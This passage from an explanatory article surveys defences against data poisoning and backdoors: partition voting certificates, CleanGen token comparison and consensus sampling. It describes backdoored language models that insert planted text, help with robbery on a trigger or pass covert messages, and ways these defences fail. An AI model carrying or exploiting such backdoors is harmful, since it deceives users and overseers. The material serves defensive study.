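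Suppose an attacker adds *r* samples. They reach at most *r* models, and the worst they can do is move *r* votes from the leading class to the runner-up. Each moved vote narrows the gap by two, so the answer cannot change as long as

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2*r*.

If 34 of 50 models choose "cat" and 16 choose "dog", "cat" leads by 18 votes. Eight added samples can reduce the vote to 26 against 24, which leaves "cat" as the answer. A ninth can tie the vote at 25 each, and the answer then stays "cat" only if ties go to "cat".

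Removing a genuine sample also changes only one part, so it counts the same as adding one. Altering a sample counts as two changes, because the training set loses the original and gains a new version that may belong in a different part. So the 34-to-16 answer is certain to stay the same only if no more than four samples are altered.

The certificate holds even if a single poisoned sample gives the attacker complete control of a model, and even if the attacker knows the hash function and aims each sample at a different part. The defender can calculate it from a possibly poisoned training set, because the same bound applies to adding and removing samples. If the models trained on that set vote 34 to 16, removing any eight samples would leave the answer unchanged. If the attacker added 200 samples, a certificate for eight doesn't guarantee that the answer would be the same without them.

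Voting also defends against backdoors, because the models vote on an image with a trigger as they would on any other input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not work on models trained without poison. A sticker that covers half a road sign might confuse any model, and no limit on the training data can prevent that.

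### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on 60,000 handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and about 39,000 German traffic signs. The last column of the table gives the largest number of added or removed samples for which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images survive |
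|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

When the training data was split into 3,000 parts, each digit-recognition model trained on only about 20 images and was wrong half the time, yet the vote was right for 93.4 per cent of the test images. The models' wrong votes were spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit usually still got the most votes.

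A large certificate requires many parts, because even a unanimous vote among *k* models can survive at most *k*/2 changes. But more parts leave less data for each model, which makes the models less accurate and narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts raised the maximum certificate from 25 to 125, but the certificate that half the images reached fell from nine to five. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half the images even without poison.

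The guarantee therefore covers changes equal to 0.85 per cent of the training data for the digits, but only 0.018 per cent for the photographs. Many attackers could add ten photographs to a collection of 50,000, so the guarantee for CIFAR-10 has little practical use.

Levine and Feizi did much better against an attacker who can change labels but not images. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0 per cent accurate, and for half the test images it was guaranteed to stay correct after 392 label changes. The training method also differed, but the result suggests that most of the accuracy loss comes from giving each model so few images. If the attacker can also add images, the guarantee no longer holds, because a new image can influence the features that all the models share.

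These certificates probably understate the protection. Levine and Feizi assume the attacker can choose a new set of poisoned samples for every test image, but a real attacker has to use one set for all of them. The certificates also assume that one poisoned sample completely controls a model, which is pessimistic. For attacks that change labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces this assumption with a worst case calculated from information inside the models.

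### A run-off between the leading classes

A plain vote counts only each model's first choice, so it ignores which of the two leading classes would be the next choice of models that voted for neither. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes between those two classes. Image classifiers score every class before choosing the highest, so each model can vote for whichever of the two it scored higher.

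For example, suppose 20 of 50 models vote for "cat", 16 vote for "dog", and the other 14 votes are spread over the remaining eight classes, with at most two votes each. With a gap of four votes, the answer stays "cat" after one added sample, but a second can produce a tie. In the run-off, 11 of those 14 models give "cat" a higher score than "dog". The vote becomes 31 to 19, and the answer stays "cat" after five added samples.

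The certificate for a run-off is harder to calculate because the attacker has more ways to change the result. Poison could knock "cat" out in the first round by lifting two other classes above it. It could also replace "dog" in the run-off with a class that does better against "cat". In this example, either route would take at least seven added samples, so the direct attack still needs the fewest. Rezaei and colleagues calculate the number of samples needed for every route and use the lowest.

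Adding a run-off to Levine and Feizi's method raised the share of test images that were correctly classified and certified by up to 4.7 percentage points on digits, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on traffic signs. The run-off requires no extra training, and the gains were largest when there was a lot of poison. Without poison, accuracy fell slightly, because the run-off includes models that had voted for neither leading class and may be less accurate on that image.

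*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) places each sample in several overlapping parts, which takes more computation. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, Rezaei and colleagues trained the models for their run-off in about three hours, but needed 47.3 hours for a version of Finite Aggregation with 16 times as many models.

The extra computing time may be better used to make each vote more reliable. Rezaei and colleagues also trained 32 models on each of 50 parts, averaged the scores within each part and then held a run-off. This certified correct answers for 47.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images against 20 added or removed samples, compared with 19.9 per cent for Finite Aggregation with a similar amount of training computation.

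### One vote per owner or per month

The number of poisoned samples is a poor measure of an attacker's effort when samples are easy to produce. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples can add thousands of poisoned ones, far more than any certificate in the table covers. If the developer puts all of a contractor's examples in the same part of the data, that contractor controls only one vote, however many examples are poisoned.

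*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) applies this idea to organisations, such as hospitals, that want a joint model without showing each other their data. Cryptography lets outside servers train one model on the combined records without reading them, but then nobody can inspect the records for poison. In SafeNet, each organisation trains its own model and submits it in encrypted form with a small set of test examples. The servers discard models that do badly on the combined test set, and the rest vote.

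In one test, 20 owners held images of the digits 1 and 7. One poisoned owner added 100 images with a white pixel in the corner, so that the model would classify a 1 with that pixel as a 7. The attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time against a model trained on the combined data, but never against SafeNet, even when nine of the 20 owners were poisoned. Accuracy on clean images was about 99 per cent with either method.

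This is an easy task, and the models were nearly always right. For harder tasks, Chaudhari and colleagues show how the number of poisoned owners that the vote can tolerate depends on the error rate of the clean models. Let *m* be the number of owners, *t* the number that are poisoned and *p* the share of inputs on which a clean model is wrong. On average, (*m* − *t*)(1 − *p*) models vote correctly, and this has to be more than half of *m*. Rearranging gives

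*t* < *m*(1 − 2*p*) / (2(1 − *p*)).

With 20 owners, the vote can tolerate eight poisoned owners if the error rate is 10 per cent, but only three if it is 40 per cent. The formula assumes that clean models make their mistakes independently, so owners whose records all contain the same error would have less protection.

On CIFAR-10, ten data owners each adapted the last layer of the same pretrained image model. The resulting models' vote was 62.8 per cent accurate, compared with about 65 per cent for one model trained on all the data. Chaudhari and colleagues could guarantee 51.9 per cent accuracy with one poisoned owner and 39.8 per cent with two.

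An attacker could still control more votes by posing as several owners. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) instead divides the data by date, since a false identity does not give an attacker more time. The developer trains one model on each month's data, and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that lasts two months can affect only two of them, even if it adds a million samples. If 15 models choose one category and nine choose another, the attack cannot change the answer, because switching two votes still leaves 13 against 11.

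Wang and Feizi tested this by training models to sort 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 news categories. A single model trained on the latest month was 54.1 per cent accurate, and a vote among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate. For a sizeable share of the headlines, an attack was certain not to change the vote if it began at most 8 to 11 months before data collection ended, or if it lasted at most 6 to 9 months. A developer who retrains every month would need almost no additional training, since the older models already exist.

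The guarantee requires that the attacker cannot choose a sample's date. A publisher's own archive probably meets this condition. An image collection distributed as a list of web addresses, some on lapsed domains, meets it only if the developer dates each picture by when it was downloaded, not by when the list was made. Even if the condition is met, an attacker who posts a little poison every month for two years can reach all 24 models.

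### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that every task has a limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the best possible learning method needs *n* clean samples to classify an input correctly, they conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than about *N*/*n* poisoned samples in a training set of *N*. "About" means up to a constant factor, which may differ between tasks but does not grow with the dataset.

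A task that requires only memorisation shows why the limit exists. Suppose a model has to learn the room numbers of 1,000 people from examples that each give one person's name and room. Knowing one person's room does not help predict another's, so the model needs roughly 1,000 random examples before it is likely to have seen a particular name. In a training set of 50,000, each name occurs about 50 times. If an attacker changes the room number in 25 of those examples, 25 true and 25 false ones remain, and no method can tell from the data which are right. Each altered example counts as two changes, so the total is 50, which equals *N*/*n* (50,000 / 1,000).

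Wang and colleagues proved that the same relationship holds for this kind of task and two others. In one, the model can already group similar inputs and only has to learn each group's name. In the other, the classes form overlapping round clouds of points. The relationship remains a conjecture for ordinary images and text. Even if it is true there, it describes an attack on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that it may overestimate what an attacker can do when the goal is to cause errors on many inputs at once, because the poison that works for one input may not work for another.

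If the conjecture is right, voting is already close to the best possible defence. A developer can divide *N* samples into *N*/*n* parts of *n* samples each. Every model then has just enough data to be right more often than not, and the vote can withstand a number of changes to the data proportional to *N*/*n*. Further progress would have to come mainly from models that need fewer samples to reach that accuracy.

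Wang and colleagues tested this by adding data augmentation, which trains a model on many altered copies of each image, for example with a different crop or colour balance. The CIFAR-10 models then needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy, and the traffic sign models needed a quarter to a third as much. The data could therefore be split into more parts without losing accuracy. As a result, the vote could withstand roughly twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on traffic signs.

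### Voting on generated text

Votes among image classifiers are easy to count because each model picks from a short list of labels. Language models rarely write exactly the same paragraph, even when they agree on its content. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on one token at a time. The winning token is added to the text that every model continues, and the models then vote on the next token.

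One changed token can alter everything after it, so a passage's certificate can be no larger than the smallest certificate among its tokens. If four tokens are certified against 9, 7, 2 and 8 poisoned samples, the passage is certified against 2. The models could also vote on whole phrases, which takes fewer rounds of voting, but slight differences in wording would split the vote.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text. Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 34 models choose "water", 16 choose "vinegar" and none choose "ammonia". Nine poisoned samples can switch nine votes from "water" to "vinegar" and tie the two, but tying "ammonia" with "water" requires switching 17 votes.

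They tested stability on models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They divided the preference data into 20 parts and repeated the test with three small language models. Against one poisoned sample, a plain vote guaranteed an average of about six tokens, or a few words. Against nine, the average fell to half a token or less, because even the first token could often change. A run-off helped, but it still could not guarantee the first token for 38 to 58 per cent of prompts.

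The validity test gave the models the beginning of a harmful answer and checked whether poisoned data could make them continue it. Voting ruled this out for an average of 20 to 25 tokens when there was one poisoned sample, and for eight or nine tokens when there were nine poisoned samples.

The guarantees were much stronger when the models had to choose a software tool for a request. The dataset had 50,000 training examples and 150 tools, and Ghitu and Wicker divided it into 500 parts of 100 examples. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different tool. That is almost the maximum for 500 models, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous.

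A certified answer can still be wrong, and the vote chose the correct tool in 67 per cent of cases, up from 40 per cent for the same language model without this training. Answering one request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because a single graphics processor ran the 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163.

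All 500 models began as the same pretrained model, which probably helps explain why they agreed so often. The certificate covers only the examples added in fine-tuning. A backdoor from pretraining would be in all 500 models, and they could all vote for the attacker's choice. The same limit applies to SafeNet's test on CIFAR-10 and to the test on HuffPost headlines, where the voting models also shared a pretrained base.

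### 250 documents and separate language models

To certify a language model against poison on the web, a developer would have to divide the pretraining text itself. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents planted a backdoor. Certifying an answer against that many added documents would take at least 501 models, even if they all agreed, because changing 250 votes would turn 501 to 0 into 251 to 250. If the models split in the same proportion as 34 to 16, it would take about 1,400.

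The experiment's largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting them into 501 parts would leave about 519 million tokens in each. At the experiment's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. A vote among 501 such models would be a poor substitute for the original.

But the certificate assumes the worst case, in which one document is enough to control a model, whereas in the experiment even 100 were too few. If a developer divided the text into ten parts, each would hold about 25 of the 250 documents. Each part would contain 26 billion tokens, enough for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, a size within the range that Souly and colleagues tested. The attack would therefore probably fail in all ten models, although the certificate for a unanimous vote among ten covers only four added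 documents. This is an inference from their results that nobody appears to have tested.

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many documents a determined attacker would need. Someone who knows the hash function can change a word here and there until a document falls into the chosen part. To control six of the ten models, with more than 100 documents in each, the attacker would need over 600. If the developer keeps the hash function secret, the documents spread out evenly and the number rises to about 1,000. Splitting the data into ten parts might therefore multiply the number of documents needed by two and a half to four.

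The closest experimental evidence comes from Ghitu and Wicker, who poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data with an attack meant to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. They compared one model trained on all the data with a vote among 20 models trained on separate parts. The attack succeeded less often against the vote in all 24 comparisons. Where the single model did worst, the success rate fell from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent. With so much poison, most or all of the 20 parts must have contained some, and no certificate applied. Part of the improvement may have come from each model training on less data and so learning less of everything, including the poison.

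Ten parts would not be enough against attacks that need fewer samples, such as the adapter backdoor that needed only 15. If 250 such examples were spread evenly over ten parts, each part would have 25, and all ten models could learn the same backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes on a small dataset would need many more parts, as in Ghitu and Wicker's test with 500.

Larger datasets make voting more effective, although they gave a single model almost no protection. A developer can keep the size of each part fixed and use the extra text to train more models. At 26 billion tokens per part, 501 parts would take about 13 trillion tokens, and the certificate would cover 250 documents whenever the vote was unanimous. Each answer would require about as much computation as running one model with 650 billion parameters, even though each of the 501 models would have only 1.3 billion.

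## Comparing a suspect model's words with those of a second model

A company that downloads a finished chatbot can run a second model alongside it and compare the two token by token, even if it can't retrain the chatbot on separate parts of the data and have the resulting models vote. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that makes this comparison as the chatbot writes its answer and overrules the suspect model where the two differ sharply.

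### How CleanGen replaces a token

When the trigger is present, a backdoored language model gives the attacker's tokens a very high probability, while a model that never trained on the poison still gives them a low one. CleanGen detects this gap, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger or what the attacker wants.

The suspect model first proposes four tokens. The reference model reads the text so far together with the four proposals, and calculates how probable it would have found each one. Every token then gets a suspicion score,

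probability in the suspect model / probability in the reference model.

CleanGen keeps tokens that score below 20. It replaces the first token that scores 20 or more with the reference model's choice and discards the proposed tokens after it, because they followed from the rejected token. The suspect model then continues from the corrected text.

One attack in the tests made a model mention McDonald's when answering unrelated questions. Suppose this model has written "Polygons appear in" and proposes four more words. The table uses invented probabilities and treats each word as one token.

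| Proposed word | Suspect model | Reference model | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | Keep |
| logo | 0.50 | 0.04 | 12.5 | Keep |
| of | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | Keep |
| McDonald's | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | Replace |

The reference model might output "many" instead, and the suspect model could then output "companies". The sentence is still about logos, because 12.5 is below the threshold.

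The threshold also limits which tokens CleanGen can reject. No probability exceeds 1, so a token can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. Any token with a higher reference probability will pass, whatever probability the suspect model gives it. The limit would be 0.2 with a threshold of 5 and 0.02 with a threshold of 50.

### Results from 2024

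Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from Meta's Llama models and backdoored with poisoned data during fine-tuning. Answer quality in the table is a score out of 10 on MT-bench, a set of general questions whose answers a language model grades. The last column compares the time per token with and without CleanGen.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success before | Attack success after | Quality before | Quality after | Time per token |
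|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative statements about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 | × 1.50 |
| A line printing "pwned!" in Python code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 | × 1.30 |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 | × 1.21 |
| Help with robbery, after banking is mentioned in the same message | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 | × 1.32 |
| Help with robbery, after an earlier message about banking | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 | × 1.19 |

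CleanGen replaced fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens in answers to ordinary questions, so quality hardly changed. Some other defences stopped individual attacks just as well but lowered quality more. Pruning, which removes part of a model's parameters, also reduced the code attack's success rate to zero, but quality fell from 5.02 to 2.90.

Running a reference model alongside a suspect one helps only if the reference model can overrule the suspect one. Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model, has one model draft tokens and another accept or reject them. When Li and colleagues used the reference model for the drafts and the backdoored model for the final choice, the single-message robbery attack still succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

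The extra time depends on how many tokens the suspect model proposes at once. A round of *k* proposals takes *k* passes through the suspect model and one through the reference model. If CleanGen replaces each token with probability *q*, the average number of passes per finished token is

(*k* + 1)*q* / (1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*).

Li and colleagues measured *q* as 0.089. With *k* = 4, the formula gives 1.43 passes, compared with one for the suspect model alone. Checking every token separately would take two passes, and proposing 20 at a time would take 2.2, because CleanGen would often discard a long run of tokens after replacing an early one. The measured times followed the same pattern, averaging 1.85 times the normal time when proposing one token at a time, 1.30 for four and 1.93 for 20.

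The number of replacements would be an unreliable sign of an attack. Four of the attacks typically caused more replacements when the trigger was present, but the code attack caused fewer than usual because the planted line was only a small part of the program. The replaced tokens themselves would be more informative, and a developer who logged them might notice "pwned!" appearing repeatedly.

### Later comparisons

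The attacks in the 2024 tests succeeded at most 77 per cent of the time, even without a defence. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports tests of CleanGen against three stronger attacks on Llama 2, which had success rates between 90 and 99.6 per cent. One of them was triggered by the emotional style of a prompt. CleanGen reduced all three success rates to zero, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers.

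Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compared six defences, including their own. On Llama 3, CleanGen had the lowest average attack success rate, 1.3 per cent. It was also the only one that needed a clean reference model and a second model running during use.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who builds the model and can poison as much of the fine-tuning data as they like. The attacker tries to make Llama 2 biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. A language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13, and the most effective attack raised the average to 0.48. CleanGen brought the scores closer to the original model's than CROW did, but didn't always fully restore them.

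CROW fine-tunes the suspect model on a few clean examples so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next. *CROW* (2024) points out that this repairs the model itself and adds nothing to the running time. In the tests by Das and colleagues, however, CROW substantially lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test, while CleanGen left them almost unchanged but required holding two language models in memory.

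### What the reference model must be

To use CleanGen, a defender needs token probabilities from both models, which rules out any service that returns only text. Both models must also split text into tokens the same way, or their probabilities would refer to different pieces of text.

Li and colleagues built their reference models by fine-tuning Llama models on 2,000 public examples. They describe the reference model as less capable than the suspect one, but the ones they tested had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and none was smaller than the suspect models. The results don't show how well a much smaller reference model would work.

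More importantly, the reference model must not have the same backdoor. If both models give the attacker's token a probability of 0.90, the token's score is 1 and it passes. Even a much weaker copy of the backdoor can let the token through. In the McDonald's example, poison that raised the reference model's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower the score from 90 to 18, just under the threshold.

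The method can still work when the reference model has a different backdoor from the suspect model, according to Li and colleagues. They used each of three models, poisoned by different attacks, as the reference for the other two. The suspect model's attack success rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in all six pairings. They left out pairs with the same backdoor, and list this case as a limitation of the method.

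Those success rates are for the suspect model's backdoor. A defender who adds an unvetted reference model could also bring a new backdoor into a system that had none. Suppose the reference model is poisoned and a prompt contains its trigger. The suspect model proposes a sensible word with a probability of 0.50, while the reference model gives that word only 0.01 and its attacker's word 0.90. The sensible word scores 50, so CleanGen replaces it with the attacker's word.

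A reference model that is independent of the suspect model may also be hard to find. The two models need matching tokens, so the obvious choice is a model from the same family, which may share pretraining data with the suspect. A backdoor planted in pretraining might then be present in both models. These tests did not cover that case, because all their attacks entered during fine-tuning.

### When the suspect model knows more

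A large gap in probability can also mean that the suspect model has learned something useful. For example, a hospital's fine-tuned model might give the right drug for a rare disease a probability of 0.95, while a general reference model whose training data rarely mentioned the disease might give it 0.02. The score would be 47.5, and CleanGen would replace the right drug with the reference model's most likely output.

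This seldom happened in the 2024 tests, probably because the questions were general and both models could answer them about equally well. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (*Merge Hijacking*, 2025) tried a less suitable reference model. Their suspect model had learned three tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a tweet contained hate speech, while the reference model had learned to sort news articles by topic. They tested one backdoor that always produced the same planted word and another that gave the wrong answer.

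| Task | Clean accuracy before CleanGen | Clean accuracy after | Planted word, success before | Planted word, success after | Wrong answer, success before | Wrong answer, success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 74.4% | 65.2% | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 72.4% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 84.6% | 59.4% | 100% | 0% | 96.4% | 70.0% |
| Does a tweet contain hate speech? | 84.8% | 56.8% | 100% | 0% | 95.8% | 71.4% |

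The clean accuracy figures are for the model with the planted word. CleanGen removed that word completely, but it also seems to have replaced many correct answers.

The limit of 0.05 may explain why the wrong answers went undetected so often. A reference model that has never learned to detect hate speech could easily give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.30 or more each. A poisoned model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95 would then score at most about 3. The planted word was easy to catch because it made no sense as an answer. When the answers are restricted to a list, the reference model must have learned the task well enough to give the wrong one a low probability.

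*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* accordingly limits its good results to settings with a trusted reference model suited to the same task. But a defender whose trusted model is just as good at the task could use it instead of the suspect one. Das and colleagues tested CleanGen with the clean original of their poisoned model as the reference. This setup favours CleanGen, but a real defender who had the clean original would have little reason to use the suspect model unless fine-tuning had added something worth keeping.

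CleanGen is therefore most useful when the trusted model is worse at choosing the best word but still gives that word a reasonable probability. A general model might rarely choose a specialist's phrasing yet give it a probability above 0.05, in which case CleanGen keeps the suspect model's better answer. Before relying on the method, a company could measure how often CleanGen changes correct answers in the company's field. General benchmarks are a poor substitute, since the two models are likely to differ least on general questions.

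### Comparisons that need no second model

Some defences need no reference model. Min and colleagues' method records how a model's internal activity changes from layer to layer on 200 clean examples. If a new prompt produces an unusual pattern, the system abstains before the model writes anything. This adds less than 0.1 per cent to the running time. On Llama 3, it left an average attack success rate of 4.2 per cent, excluding one model that misbehaved even without its trigger. It also blocked 12.5 per cent of harmless prompts, which CleanGen would have answered with a few words changed.

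*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) compares a model with itself. It is meant for models that write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. The model predicts each token twice, once from the whole prompt and once from only the part that states what the circuit must do. If the two predictions differ by an amount *D*, the whole prompt gets the weight

exp(−β*D*),

where β sets how quickly the weight falls. When the predictions agree, *D* is near zero and the whole prompt counts almost fully. When something outside the requirements changes the prediction sharply, the method relies mainly on the requirements. It needs no second model, but it depends on the trigger being outside the requirements. A backdoor that responded to a type of circuit would probably affect both predictions.

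### Harm spread over many plausible tokens

CleanGen judges each token separately, so it may miss harm that shows only across several tokens. Suppose a poisoned model writes ten tokens in a row with a probability of 0.60 each, and the reference model gives each of them 0.20. Each token scores 0.60/0.20 = 3 and passes, but the poisoned model is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely as the reference model to write the whole phrase.

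Slanted writing might be expected to take this form, yet CleanGen reduced the success rate of the attack on Joe Biden from 35 to 2 per cent. This may be because hostile text still contains a few words to which a clean model assigns a very low probability. Replacing one of them also changes what the suspect model writes next, because that model continues from the corrected sentence. Das and colleagues also found that bias fell, although some of it remained.

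A subtler attack could be harder to stop. Draganov and colleagues instilled a preference for the United Kingdom using training answers that never mentioned it, and such a preference might show up in small choices of emphasis. Li and colleagues did not test CleanGen against this kind of poison, or against poison designed with the comparison in mind.

Multiplying the scores over a whole answer would expose the ten-word phrase, but it would also raise many false alarms. The suspect model tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so the product usually grows with length even when neither model is poisoned. At an average score of 1.1 per token, a harmless answer would pass 20 after 32 tokens. Comparing whole answers therefore requires a different rule, and probably more than two models.

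## Consensus sampling: answering only where models agree

Consensus sampling compares whole answers from several models and gives no answer when too few agree. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, developed it with the cryptographers Yael Tauman Kalai and Or Zamir. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) presents it as a defence against harm that nobody could find by inspecting an answer, such as a security hole hidden in working code or a secret message encoded in a picture of a cat.

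The medical lookup could not catch such harm, because it needs a claim to look up. Consensus sampling works without a definition of harm. A computer can calculate how likely each of several models was to produce a particular piece of code or picture, and an answer that only one model would give is suspect.

### How the system accepts an answer

The operator runs *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which ones. The operator also sets *R*, the number of attempts the system may make. Each question then goes through four steps:

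1. The system picks one of the *k* models at random, and that model writes an answer.
2. Every model calculates the probability with which it would have given exactly that answer.
3. The system accepts the answer with a probability of (mean of the *s* lowest probabilities) / (mean of all *k* probabilities).
4. If the system rejects the answer, it starts again with a new random pick. After *R* rejections it abstains.

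If all the models assign the same probability to an answer, the two means are equal and the system always accepts it. If *s* of the models would never give the answer, the ratio is zero and the system always rejects it.

Suppose an operator runs three models, assumes that two are safe and allows three attempts (*k* = 3, *s* = 2, *R* = 3). A question has three possible answers, A, B and C, and C is harmful. The third model is poisoned and strongly favours C.

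| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 (poisoned) | Mean of all three | Mean of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.250 | 68% |
| B | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.327 | 0.245 | 75% |
| C (harmful) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.307 | 0.010 | 3.3% |

An operator who picked a model at random would get C 30.7 per cent of the time. With consensus sampling, an attempt returns C only if the system draws it and then accepts it, which has a probability of 0.307 × 0.033, or 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.25 for A and 0.245 for B, so an attempt returns some answer with probability 0.505 and fails with probability 0.495.

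The probability that three attempts in a row fail is 0.495³, so the system abstains about 12 per cent of the time. It returns A in 43.5 per cent of cases, B in 42.6 per cent and C in 1.7 per cent.

### Why the risk has a limit

A model's risk is the probability that it gives a harmful answer. Under consensus sampling, the system's risk is at most *R* times the mean risk of the *s* safest models. The proof is short:

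1. In any attempt, the chance of drawing a particular answer is the mean of its *k* probabilities, because the system is equally likely to pick each model.
2. The system then accepts the answer with the ratio given above. Multiplying the two cancels the mean of all *k*, so the chance that an attempt returns this answer is exactly the mean of its *s* lowest probabilities.
3. The *s* lowest probabilities cannot have a higher mean than the probabilities from any other *s* models, including the *s* safest. Adding this up over all harmful answers, an attempt returns something harmful with a probability no greater than the mean risk of the *s* safest models.
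4. The system makes at most *R* attempts, so its total risk is at most *R* times that figure.

The proof doesn't use the content of the answers, so the bound holds for any set of answers that someone might call harmful, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of yet.

In the example, the two safe models each have a risk of 1 per cent, so the bound is 3 per cent. The actual risk is lower because many runs end early with A or B. The next table shows the effect of changing the number of attempts.

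| Attempts allowed (*R*) | Abstention | Chance of C | Bound on the chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 2 | 24.5% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 1.7% | 3% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 10% |

The bound keeps growing, but the chance of C levels off at 0.01/0.505, or about 2 per cent. An operator could not calculate this ceiling for a real language model, because that requires adding up probabilities over every text the models might write. The operator can therefore rely only on the guarantee in the last column.

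Either safe model on its own would give C only 1 per cent of the time, so consensus sampling does slightly worse than a model known to be safe. It is useful when the operator doesn't know which models are safe.

The attacker gains nothing by making the third model favour C more strongly, because the two lowest of the three probabilities have a mean of at most 0.01 whatever probability that model gives C. The attacker can still influence which answer comes out, and the researchers measured this influence in bits. They showed that the system behaves as if the safe models had written *R* candidate answers and the attacker had then chosen either one of them or abstention. With *R* = 3 the attacker has four options, which is two bits of information.

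That limit applies to each question separately, so over 1,000 questions a poisoned model could pass on up to 2,000 bits, enough for a message of about 250 characters. Also, at a risk of 1.7 per cent per question, someone who asked the same question 40 times would have about an even chance of seeing C at least once.

Taking the middle of the three probabilities is a simpler way to suppress C. The middle values are 0.50 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.01 for C, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives C a chance of 1.1 per cent. But nobody knows how to sample efficiently from these middle values when there are too many possible answers to list. This method also never abstains, so it gives no warning when the safe models have little in common and its protection is weak. The three researchers proved that any rule that abstains less often than consensus sampling must allow a larger increase in risk in the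 worst case.

### How many models an attacker must reach

The guarantee fails only if fewer than *s* models are safe on the question. An attacker therefore has to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* of the models. That means two of three models when *s* = 2, and three of five when *s* = 3.

The method can help an attacker who does reach enough models. Suppose model 2 in the example has the same backdoor as model 3 and gives the same probabilities. The two lowest probabilities for C are now 0.01 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.455. The system never returns A, because two models give it a probability of zero. Within three attempts, the system returns C about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a model picked at random.

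The operator could guard against this by setting *s* to 1, which protects the system as long as any one model is safe. In the same example, C then appears 2.7 per cent of the time, but the system abstains on 70 per cent of attempts. How far to lower *s* depends on how likely it is that one source of poison reached several models.

The bound also offers little protection if even the safe models misbehave fairly often. Kalai gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. If a jailbreak works on today's models perhaps 5 per cent of the time, a factor of 10 raises the bound to 50 per cent. The same factor gives a bound of only one in 100 million for a particular security hole that a sound model would write once in a billion answers.

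The method is also better suited to backdoors than to jailbreaks because a backdoor normally exists only in models whose training data the attacker reached. A model without the backdoor should be extremely unlikely to run an attacker's command in response to a meaningless trigger. A single jailbreak prompt, by contrast, often works on many language models, including models from different developers, so all *k* could fail together.

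### Overlap and the cost of abstaining

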